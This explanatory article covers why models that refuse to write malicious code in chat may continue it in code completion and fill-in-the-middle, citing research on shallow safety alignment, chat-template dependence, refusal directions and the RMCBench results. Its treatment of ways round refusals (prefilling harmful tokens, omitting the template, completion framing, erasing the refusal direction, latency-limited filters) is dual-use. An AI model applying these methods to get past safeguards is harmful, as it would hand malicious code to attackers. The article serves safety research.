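# Code completion and fill-in-the-middle: why models may continue malicious code that they refuse to write in chat

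## How do chat, code completion and fill-in-the-middle differ?

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that predicts the code that comes next as a developer types and offers to insert it. Older tools completed one word at a time, such as the name of a function. Current ones run on large language models and can propose a line, a loop or a whole function. Companies also build chat assistants on language models, sometimes the same ones, and train these assistants to refuse certain requests. These include requests for malicious code, which is code written to do harm, such as ransomware, as opposed to ordinary code with accidental security flaws. In code completion, the model may receive an unfinished file instead of a request, and researchers have asked whether a model that refuses to write malicious code in chat will continue the same code in a file.

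### Next-token prediction and the chat template

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Training adjusts the model to give real text a high probability.

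A base model is trained on a very large body of text and code, and it continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. An instruct model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions in conversation, and often to refuse some requests.

A language model continues a sequence of tokens whether or not it was trained for chat, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. A conversation reaches the model as one string in which special markers separate the speakers. The fixed pattern of markers is called the chat template. For a single question, the string consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The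 string ends there, and whatever the model writes next is the reply.

Models depend heavily on these markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different templates, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong one. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Separate software applies the template to the messages before the model runs, and it can skip this step. In completion mode there is no conversation, and the model continues the text or code it receives.

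### The fill-in-the-middle format

In an editor, the cursor is usually somewhere inside a file, but plain left-to-right continuation uses only the code above the cursor. Adding a missing import statement or finishing a half-written function also requires the code below.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) dealt with this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* by rearranging the training data, without changing the model's architecture. Their program takes a document and, with a set probability (one half in the main experiments), cuts it at random into three pieces: a prefix, a middle and a suffix. It then moves the middle to the end and marks the start of each piece with a special token, called a sentinel. The model therefore reads the prefix, the suffix, the middle and finally a token that marks the end of the text.

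Training then works as it does on any other text. The model learns to predict each token in all three pieces from the tokens before it. But when it reaches the middle, it has already read the suffix, so it learns P(middle | prefix, suffix), while an ordinary model would learn only P(middle | prefix). The end token signals that the new code has joined up with the suffix, and the software keeps sampling tokens until it appears. When the model can't produce it within a reasonable length, the result is often poor.

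Bavarian and colleagues also tried putting the suffix first. The model can then reuse its stored computations for the suffix while a developer types, because typing only adds to the end of the prefix. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) chose this order for a family of completion models at JetBrains, which makes programming editors. They applied it to half the files in pretraining. In a later stage they replaced the random cuts with more realistic ones, so that the missing piece was often the body of a function or loop and never exceeded 700 characters.

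Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) spread quickly, partly because models can learn it without getting worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction. Bavarian and colleagues found this when they compared models trained with and without the rearranged documents, in eight sizes from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on both code and natural language. Adding the skill later, by fine-tuning a finished model, took much more computation to reach a similar level. Developers therefore have a good reason to teach FIM during pretraining, and the makers of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, among others, have built it into their models. Such a model can already fill gaps in code before anyone trains it to hold a conversation or to refuse.

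### One function, two prompts

Suppose a developer wants a Python function that averages a list of numbers. The file so far looks like this, with the cursor after the equals sign:

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the mean of a list, or 0 if it is empty."""
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    total = 
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The developer could open a chat window and ask for the function, or stay in the file and wait for a suggestion.

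| | Chat request | FIM prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | A sentence asking for a function that averages a list | The unfinished file and the position of the cursor |
| What the software adds | Markers around the user's turn | A sentinel before the prefix, which runs from `def` to `total = `, and a sentinel before the suffix, the last line |
| Where the prompt stops | After the marker that opens the assistant's turn | After the sentinel that opens the middle |
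| A typical output | A short introduction, the whole function and perhaps an explanation | `sum(numbers)` and the end token |

In the chat request, the user states a purpose. In the FIM prompt, the only clues to the purpose are the function's name, its comment and the surrounding lines. A friendly opening sentence is normal in a chat reply, but it would break the program if the model inserted it between `total = ` and the last line.

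### From keystroke to suggestion

In a commercial product, the model is only one part of the system. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into four steps: the tool collects context, prepares the input, runs the model and filters the output.

Code completion tools start collecting context from the code around the cursor. GitHub Copilot also draws on other open files and the rest of the workspace, as VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes. Before collecting this context, it tries to avoid a new request by checking whether the developer is typing along with an earlier suggestion, whether a stored suggestion still fits, and whether a request from the previous keystroke is still running. JetBrains' system searches the project for code that resembles the lines near the cursor. It scores resemblance by the share of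 pieces two snippets have in common, a crude measure that is quick to compute. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) notes that a smaller model with better context can outperform a larger one.

Next the tool arranges this material into a prompt and may run security checks on it. Some products also decide at this point whether to call the model. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier at JetBrains that uses signals such as typing speed to predict whether a suggestion would be welcome. The classifier stopped around 20% of requests before they reached the model.

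Code completion often uses a model trained specifically for it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company trains its own because general chat models write good code on request but fill gaps badly. They insert code in the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. Mellum, another completion model, has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all three of its training stages are aimed at completion.

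Filtering is everything the tool does to the model's raw output before showing it as grey text. The tool may rank candidates, correct the indentation, drop code that does not compile, cut a long suggestion down to one block and apply security filters. The developer then presses tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing.

All of this has to happen in a fraction of a second, while the developer is still typing. QCon SF's *Speaker* page for David Cheney, the engineer who led Copilot's proxy service, describes his talk on how Copilot handles 400 million completion requests a day with an average response time of under 200 milliseconds. According to GitHub's blog post *Copilot*, most responses appear in under 400 milliseconds. Pavlichenko and colleagues aimed to serve 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds, and report that a request typically takes 400, rising to 700 at busy times. These figures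 do not all measure the same thing.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this time limit weakens the security checks on the output. They infer this from the design of the tools and did not time the checks, but JetBrains' experience with a different kind of filter, which predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion rather than whether it is harmful, makes it plausible. De Moor and colleagues compared simple decision-tree classifiers for this task with transformer classifiers, which can read the code itself. At some settings the transformers removed more unwanted suggestions and fewer useful ones. JetBrains has nonetheless moved towards the simpler kind, mainly because it could not guarantee that a transformer would run fast enough on its customers' many different computers. A safety filter that had to understand code would face the same trade-off, at least if it ran on the developer's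 machine. The constraint is looser on a provider's own servers, where the hardware is uniform.

Some completions never reach a server, though. JetBrains' editors offer a small model that works offline. The system in *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) runs a local model of 121 million parameters by default and calls a large cloud model only when necessary, which cut use of the large model by 46.3% on average. A check on the provider's server would miss every suggestion that a local model produced alone.

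### Where a refusal would go

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. In chat, it is usually a sentence or two addressed to the user, sometimes with a reason or a safer alternative. Researchers can count these responses to calculate the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

An inline suggestion has no natural place for a refusal. The tool presents whatever the model writes as a proposed piece of the file, so the model can decline only in code. It could write a comment explaining that it will not continue, but developers train completion models to avoid chatter. An early version of GitHub's model padded its suggestions with comments because the training had rewarded length, and GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary commentary. The model could also leave a stub, a placeholder that raises an error where the working code should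 be. But Pavlichenko and colleagues treated stubs in empty functions as unhelpful, and added a round of preference training to make such outputs rarer. Neither change was aimed at refusals, but together they discourage the two forms that a refusal in code would most easily take.

That leaves an empty suggestion, which is hard to interpret. At JetBrains, only 31% of model runs lead to a suggestion on the screen. When nothing appears, developers and outside researchers can't tell whether the model declined, a filter removed the output, or the tool offered no suggestion because the timing was poor. A count of empty suggestions is therefore a poor substitute for a refusal rate.

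GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions lists content filters and a system prompt with a "mandated refusal response" for requests that may breach its guidelines. According to the card, the model's output is restricted to code edits, so the refusal is presumably a signal to the software, and the developer would see no suggestion.

### Five settings

Studies of malicious code completion use "completion" for several setups that differ in what the model receives and in whether training has given it any way to decline.

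| Setting | What the model receives | Chat template | Room for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion task inside chat | A message that contains unfinished code and asks the model to finish it | Yes | An ordinary reply |
| Inline suggestion product | Context that the editor has collected, in the vendor's format | Depends on the vendor | Mostly an empty suggestion |
| Base model with FIM tokens | A prefix and a suffix with sentinels | No | None that anyone has trained |
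| Instruct model without its template | Raw text or FIM tokens | No | Trained, but in a different format |
| Coding agent | Instructions, files and the results of commands, over many steps | Usually | A reply, or a halt partway through |

When a user asks for a code completion in chat, the model still sees a user's turn and writes a reply, so its refusal training applies as directly as it would to any other message. Chat models often complete code less well this way than base models do with sentinels. In *From Completion to Editing*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on CrossCodeEval, a test of completion that draws on several files. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reproduced the missing code exactly in 57.1% of cases, while the instruct version, with the task explained in words, did so in 23.4%. But Claude 4 Sonnet, also working from an explanation in words,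 did about as well as the base model, at 57.5%.

Zhang and colleagues say that the FIM format conflicts with an instruct model's chat template, so anyone who wants standard FIM from such a model has to leave the template out. The model has still had refusal training, but the prompt lacks the markers that surrounded every example in that training. Experiments are needed to show how much of the training still has an effect. Commercial services offer something close to this. DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* accepts a prompt and an optional suffix for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no list of messages and no roles. V4 models also answer ordinary chat messages, according to the feature list of cohesion-org's *deepseek-go*, a third-party programming library. Mistral AI's *Fim Endpoints* also take a bare prompt, but their default model, Codestral, is a code specialist.

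Coding agents are closer to chat than to completion because they start from an instruction, which gives the model a point at which to refuse. In its agent mode, Copilot takes on a task across several files and runs commands, and a related product turns a written issue into a proposed set of changes. However, most of the model's output goes into files, where nobody may read it line by line. The distinction between agents and inline suggestions is also becoming less clear. Copilot now offers next edit suggestions, which use a custom GitHub model to propose changes elsewhere in the file based on recent edits, without any chat or instruction.

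Researchers most easily confuse inline products with base models, because both complete code at a cursor. Zhang and colleagues write that fill-in-the-middle typically relies on base models without safety training, and they cite attacks on Copilot as evidence of the danger. But Cheng and colleagues, who ran those attacks, list Copilot's engine as a fine-tuned version of Codex, an OpenAI code model, with security checks before and after it, so they were not testing a bare base model. A harmful suggestion from Copilot has passed through the whole pipeline, and we can't tell from the suggestion alone whether the model, the prompt or the filter was at fault. A base model has no filter or refusal training, so a harmful completion from one doesn't show that a safeguard failed.

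## Why might a model that refuses in chat continue the same code in a file?

There are at least five plausible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same product. The completion model may never have had refusal training. If it did, its refusals may depend on the chat template, or on the model generating the first words of a reply itself. Safety training may also have included too little code, or the model may not detect what the code is for. Most of the experiments on these questions tested chat models with harmful requests in ordinary language rather than unfinished files, so applying their results to code is largely an inference.

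### The completion model may never have learned to refuse

Code completion and chat often use different models, even when one company supplies both, as GitHub does. A product that refuses to write code in its chat panel but continues the same code in a file may be running two models, only one of which has learned to refuse.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the effect of such training on two models of the time. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of each model, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the chat version in none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

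The base models could still continue a refusal once it was started for them. When the researchers began each response with a short apology and the words "but I cannot", harmful output fell to 2.1% for base Llama and 1.0% for base Gemma. Pretraining data contains plenty of refusals, so a base model has learned how they usually continue. But it is unlikely to start one itself, especially in a source file, where the next line is nearly always more code.

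A model without refusal training would be expected to write malicious code whether it is given an unfinished file or a plain request, with or without a chat template. Comparing the base and instruct versions of one code model, both in FIM format, would test this directly. Cases where the same model refuses in chat but continues the code in a file need a different explanation.

### Refusals may depend on the chat template

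During refusal training, harmful requests usually appear between the same chat markers, and the refusal follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model may therefore learn to refuse partly in response to these markers, which a standard fill-in-the-middle prompt doesn't contain.

In 2024, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind in Llama 2-Chat (*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*). They gave the unmodified model 400 direct harmful requests, and a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harm score to 2.75% of the responses when the chat markers were present and 11.75% when they were absent. On AdvBench, an older and easier set of requests, the share was 0.19% either way.

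*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on three newer but small instruct models, using two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The percentages below are attack success rates for the unmodified models.

| Model | HarmBench, with template | HarmBench, without | SORRY-Bench, with template | SORRY-Bench, without |
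|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.2% | 35.4% | 26.7% | 35.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 11.6% | 17.8% | 16.0% | 19.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.7% | 33.9% | 36.3% | 44.9% |

The rate rose in all six comparisons, and for Llama on HarmBench it nearly tripled. But more than half of the harmful requests still failed without the template. Some of those failures may have been rambling or irrelevant answers rather than refusals, but the models had not reverted to the behaviour of base models. Removing only part of the template had uneven effects. Qwen's rate on HarmBench was 48.8% when only the role markers were missing, higher than the 32.1% with no template at all.

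Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this dependence inside six chat models. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, they studied the template tokens between the end of a request and the start of the reply, comparing harmful and harmless requests of equal length. At the last position before the reply, the models drew relatively more information from the template tokens, and less from the request itself, when the request was harmful.

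That is only a correlation, so Leong and colleagues also intervened. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced some of its internal values with values from a harmless one. Replacing the values at the template positions moved the model strongly towards compliance, while replacing them at the positions of the request itself had much less effect in most of the models. By the time the reply starts, the template tokens seem to hold most of the information that determines whether the model refuses. The experiment did not remove these tokens, though, and Budathoki's results suggest that a model with no template can still collect some of the information elsewhere.

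Template dependence also matters to a company that turns an instruct model into a completion model. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics problems without the chat markers. The share of harmful responses rose from 11.75% to 40.08% in tests without the markers, but only from 2.75% to 7.83% in tests with them. Budathoki and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, again without a template. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% to 41.0% without the template, but only from 16.0% to 19.2% with it. Their HarmBench results were less consistent, and Llama's rate without the template fell slightly. Neither group trained on code, but if completion training has the same effect, a developer who tests the finished model only in chat will miss most of the increase in harmful responses.

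If refusals depend on the chat template, removing it should make them rarer even when the request is an ordinary sentence, and restoring it should bring them back.

### Refusals may depend on the first few tokens

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the 330 harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues suspected that safety training had changed how replies begin but little else about the model's behaviour.

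To check, they compared the chat and base versions of Llama and Gemma token by token. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmful answer from another model. At position k, both versions received the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and each gave a probability for every possible next token. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

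D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) · log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two versions give every token the same probability, and it grows when the chat version gives high probability to tokens that the base version gives low probability. For both models the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was a few words long, the chat model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

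When its reply already began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found the same weakness in later models. In its tests, 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates on AdvBench from almost 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more robust, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

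Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train refusals. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalise. Training therefore has little influence on how the model continues after a harmful opening.

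An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chat model can begin its reply to a harmful request in only two ways. It starts with a refusal phrase 98% of the time, which always leads to a refusal, and with code 2% of the time. After starting with code, it stops and refuses in 5% of cases. The chance of a refusal in chat is:

0.98 + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.981, or 98.1%

Now suppose the reply has already begun with code. The refusal phrase is no longer available as an opening, so the first term disappears and the code opening becomes certain:

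1 × 0.05 = 0.05, or 5%

The same model refuses 98.1% of the time in chat but only 5% of the time after a code opening. If its developers then train it to stop after a code opening in 90% of cases, its refusal rate in chat rises only from 98.1% to 99.8%, so the two models would look almost the same in a test that uses only fresh chat replies.

Code before the cursor resembles an answer that has already begun. In chat, the model writes the reply from its first token, which is where refusals normally start. When the model completes a file, the developer has already written the imports, the function's name and perhaps half of its body, so the model begins after that point. A fill-in-the-middle (FIM) prompt also includes the code after the cursor, which fixes how the answer ends.

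Code completion can differ from these experiments in two ways. In the experiments, the harmful request came before the partial answer, in its chat template. A source file may contain no request, which probably makes a refusal less likely than the experiments suggest. The code so far may also be harmless, which may leave the model with nothing to refuse.

A required output format can leave no room for a refusal, even at the start of a reply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports this effect on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where the model had to answer with a single letter. An inline suggestion is similarly restricted because it must be code that fits at the cursor.

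Developers can train models to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, its rate of harmful output after five tokens of such an answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between token positions 20 and 100, on average across three models.

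This protection also has limits. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B given the kind of training that Qi and colleagues proposed. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with about 1% or fewer for the ordinary version. The training helped, but many source files are longer than 500 tokens.

If shallow alignment is the cause, refusals should become rarer as the partial answer gets longer, with most of the drop in the first few tokens. Refusals should return when the model can start a new reply, even if the code in its context has not changed.

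### Safety training may cover less ground than pretraining

Pretraining covers a vast range of text, including code in many languages, while safety training uses far fewer examples. A request may therefore take a form that the model handles well but has rarely or never seen in a refusal example. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*.

Code is an obvious candidate for such a gap. In a typical refusal example, a person asks for something harmful and the model declines, each in a sentence or two. A half-written program looks very different, yet a coding model can easily continue it. Outsiders can't easily check whether developers also train on harmful code. Qi and colleagues, for instance, could only add further training to the finished Llama chat model, because its original safety training was not public.

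*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) tested adapted versions of Llama 3 8B on requests that had changed form but kept their meaning. The models' ability to do tasks carried over to the new form better than their safe behaviour did. Mismatched generalization predicts this difference, though the experiment did not use unfinished source files.

*Jailbroken* describes a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which training to be helpful conflicts with training to be safe. Both causes may apply to completion. A model that has learned to fill every gap with working code may continue malicious code even if it has seen such code in safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on the same two ideas, notes that researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail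 under particular attacks. A low refusal rate on code is weak evidence for a gap in the training data, because competing objectives could produce the same result.

If mismatched generalization is a cause, models should refuse less often when given code even in an ordinary chat, with the template intact and no part of the reply already written. RMCBench comes close to testing this, because it tests chat models on both writing malicious code and completing it. Training on refusal examples that contain code should also help more than training on the same number of examples in ordinary language.

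### Malicious intent may be harder to recognise in code

A chat request usually states its purpose, whereas code mostly shows operations. A program that encrypts every file in a folder could be a backup tool or ransomware, depending partly on who holds the key and whether the files' owner agreed. That information may be in another file or nowhere in the project. An inline completion tool sends the model only part of the project, and the code the model has to fill in may be an ordinary loop.

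This explanation, in which the model detects little sign of harm, is easy to confuse with mismatched generalization, in which the model may detect the harm clearly but has not learned to refuse when harm takes that form. Both lead to the same output, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining the model's internals.

Much of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

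r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in activation space. The researchers calculated it at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then kept the version that controlled refusal best and called it the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

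Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

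In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen reported that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered harmful requests written as code, its activations were close to those for benign code and away from the refusal direction. This was not the case for the requests it refused. They calculated the direction from 50 refused code requests and 50 samples of benign code, so it differs from the one Arditi and colleagues found with ordinary instructions. The result shows that the answered requests did not activate the model's usual signal for refusing code, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it without refusing.

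Measurements of how models represent harmfulness are mixed. The asymmetry study trained a simple classifier, or probe, to separate harmful from benign requests using a model's activations. The probe was almost perfect in the middle layers when requests were in plain text. When the same requests were in a changed form, it ranked a harmful request above a benign one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then copied activations from the plain harmful request into the model while it processed the changed one. They concluded that the weaker signal was a direct cause of the unsafe responses. Changing a request's form can therefore make harm harder for a model to detect, even when the meaning stays the same.

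Yet models often answer harmful requests even while their activations carry a strong signal of harm. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found that successful attacks suppressed some safety-related attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, but left others active. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through replies, and trained a probe on the activations there to separate harmful from benign conversations. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, but consistently less accurate at the last ordinary token of the reply.

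Poor recognition is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem for openly harmful text. It is a stronger explanation for code that would look normal to a human reviewer, which these experiments did not test. If the explanation is correct, the model should refuse more often when a comment in the file states the purpose plainly, and a probe for harmfulness should find only a weak signal in the files that the model continues.

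### Predictions that separate the explanations

An obvious test is to restore the chat template, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tried something similar. They inserted the assistant marker again partway through harmful answers. For Claude Sonnet 4, this brought the refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model's refusal training could therefore still take effect late in a reply.

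The result fits template dependence, because a familiar marker is back. It fits shallow alignment equally well, because the marker also starts a new reply. Two other results from the same study help a little in choosing between these explanations. Activations at the assistant marker revealed harm much more clearly than activations at an inserted line break, which suggests that the marker itself matters. But asking Gemma-2-9B whether its previous response was harmful caught at least 95% of harmful answers after 500 tokens, so a new turn with a direct question can also work.

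Changing one thing at a time separates the explanations more clearly. The table shows what each explanation alone would predict for a model that readily continues malicious code in a file.

| Explanation | Send the same file in a chat message | Make a plain request without the template | State the purpose in a comment in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | Still no refusals | No refusals | Still no refusals |
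| Template dependence | Refusals return | Fewer refusals than in chat | Little change |
| Shallow alignment | Refusals return | As many refusals as in chat | Little change |
| Mismatched generalization | Little change | As many refusals as in chat | Little change |
| Unrecognised intent | Little change | As many refusals as in chat | More refusals |

Sending the plain request without a template separates template dependence from shallow alignment, because the model still writes the first word of its answer. Budathoki and colleagues ran this test on their three small models and found that harmful responses increased, which supports template dependence as part of the cause.

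Adding a comment to the file is a less clean test. The comment reveals the code's purpose, but it also adds the kind of ordinary language that safety training covers well, so more refusals could support either unrecognised intent or mismatched generalization. A probe for harmfulness could help decide between them. If the probe's signal was already strong without the comment, the model had detected the harm and continued anyway.

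## Do chat models refuse less when asked to finish malicious code than to write it?

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), the main published test, found that chat models refused less on average when asked to finish malicious code than when asked to write it, though the size of the difference depends heavily on which writing requests are used for comparison. The test put unfinished programs into ordinary chat messages, so the chat template was in place and the model wrote its reply from the first word. A missing template or a partly written answer therefore can't explain the drop in refusals. The test covered 11 instruct models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

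### How RMCBench posed the task

RMCBench is a set of 473 prompts that ask for malicious code in different ways. To build it, Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for malware repositories with at least 200 stars and found 392. GPT-3.5 summarised what the code did, and two of the researchers corrected the summaries and removed duplicates and irrelevant material.

| Type of prompt | Number | What the model receives | Average refusal rate |
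|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | 80 | A description that contains a malicious keyword, such as "virus" | 60.80% |
| Keyword-free request | 102 | A description of what the program does, without such words | 28.43% |
| Jailbreak request | 100 | A keyword-free request inside a template meant to prevent refusals | 36.18% |
| Completion | 100 | A malicious program with a part missing | 15.36% |
| Translation | 91 | A whole malicious program to convert into another language | 7.29% |

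The completion prompts came from 91 single-file programs that did not depend on outside code. For 80 of the prompts, the researchers removed a function, a block or a few lines, and put a placeholder in the gap with a comment describing what the missing part did. The gaps averaged 3.8 lines and never exceeded 17. The other 20 prompts supplied little more than the start of a function, which is close to asking for the function outright.

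The researchers tested completion inside chat rather than true fill-in-the-middle. They used a plain-text placeholder and followed each open model's own chat format, so the results don't carry over directly to inline suggestions or base models.

Each model answered each prompt once, which produced 5,203 responses. GPT-4 sorted them into refusals, harmful responses and unclear ones. The judge has to read the whole response, because one that opens with an apology can still be harmful. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a small coding model on harmful data and examined 32 requests for which the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. The model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

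Two of the researchers checked GPT-4's labels on a sample of 269 responses. They report an accuracy of 96.2%, but that figure weights each label by how often GPT-4 used it. Unweighted, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 237 of the 269 responses, or 88.1%. Most of the disagreements were over responses that the humans found unclear and GPT-4 labelled harmful. These errors inflate the share of harmful responses but hardly affect refusals, of which GPT-4 counted 65 and the humans 60. The refusal rates are therefore more reliable than the share of harmful responses. However, GPT-4 was grading its own responses as well as other models', and Young and Moody (2026) point out in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* that the study gives no statistic for how consistently its human reviewers labelled responses.

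### A gap of 13 or 45 points

The average refusal rate for completion requests was 45 percentage points lower than for explicit requests, but only 13 points lower than for keyword-free requests.

Explicit requests are the fairer comparison if most of the unfinished programs name their purpose in a comment or function name, and keyword-free requests are fairer if most show only operations. Chen and colleagues made sure that enough malicious code remained around each gap, but they report a single refusal rate for all 100 completion prompts, without separating files that contain a giveaway word from those that don't. Removing the keywords from ordinary requests lowered the refusal rate by 32 points, so wording alone could account for most of the difference between explicit requests and completion prompts.

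The study's summary gives average refusal rates of 40.36% for all requests in words and 11.52% for all prompts containing code. These averages are harder to interpret because the first includes jailbreak requests and the second includes code translation. Unexpectedly, models refused more often on average with the jailbreak templates than without them, perhaps because developers had trained some models to recognise well-known templates.

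Neither gap was measured by giving a model the same program both as a description and as a file with a section missing. The descriptions cover a wider pool of malware than the 91 programs, so the two sets may differ in the kinds of malware and programming languages they contain. Such differences could affect the gaps, since among the prompts that contained code, models refused 15.82% of those in Python but only 4.33% of those in Go.

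Some benchmarks mix requests for programs with requests for knowledge, such as how a type of malware works, and models may treat the two differently. This mismatch is unimportant for RMCBench because almost all of its prompts ask for code. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models classify the prompts, and the majority label was "executable code" for more than 99% of them.

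Completion and translation are a closer match, because the researchers built both sets of prompts from the same programs. Models refused translation about half as often as completion, even though the translation prompts showed the whole malicious program. If models complied only because they failed to recognise malicious code, showing them more of it should make them refuse more often. However, the completion prompts had an extra comment in English, which may have made their purpose easier to recognise.

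Chen and colleagues suggest that working out what code does leaves a model with less attention for safety. They did not look inside the models to test this, but as support they report that refusals become rarer as the input grows. In their data, 65.68% of completion refusals were on prompts under 500 tokens and none were on prompts above 2,500. But the percentages across lengths add up to 100, so they are shares of all refusals rather than refusal rates. Most refusals could be on short prompts because most prompts were short, so we can't tell from these figures whether a longer file makes a model less likely to refuse.

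Template dependence and shallow alignment cannot explain the gap. The remaining explanations are that safety training covers too little code, that malicious intent is hard to recognise in code, and that models have a strong tendency to complete whatever the user supplies.

### Which differences are larger than chance

With about 100 prompts of each type, a gap of a few points for a single model could easily be luck. For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ prompts, the approximate 95% margin of error on the difference is:

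1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

GPT-4 refused 36 of the 102 keyword-free requests (35.29%) and 13 of the 100 completion prompts (13%). The difference is 22.3 points, and the margin is:

1.96 × √[ (0.353 × 0.647)/102 + (0.13 × 0.87)/100 ] = 0.114, or 11.4 points

The true drop is therefore likely to be between about 11 and 34 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Llama-3-8B's rate instead rose by 6.6 points, from 28.43% to 35%. The margin of error is 12.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 19.

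The table gives the same calculation for every model. Minus signs mean that the model refused completion less often than keyword-free requests.

| Model | Explicit request | Keyword-free request | Completion | Change from keyword-free to completion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 88.75% | 69.61% | 28% | −41.6 ± 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 81.25% | 44.12% | 14% | −30.1 ± 11.8 |
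| GPT-4 | 75.00% | 35.29% | 13% | −22.3 ± 11.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.50% | 43.14% | 23% | −20.1 ± 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.00% | 22.55% | 4% | −18.5 ± 9.0 |
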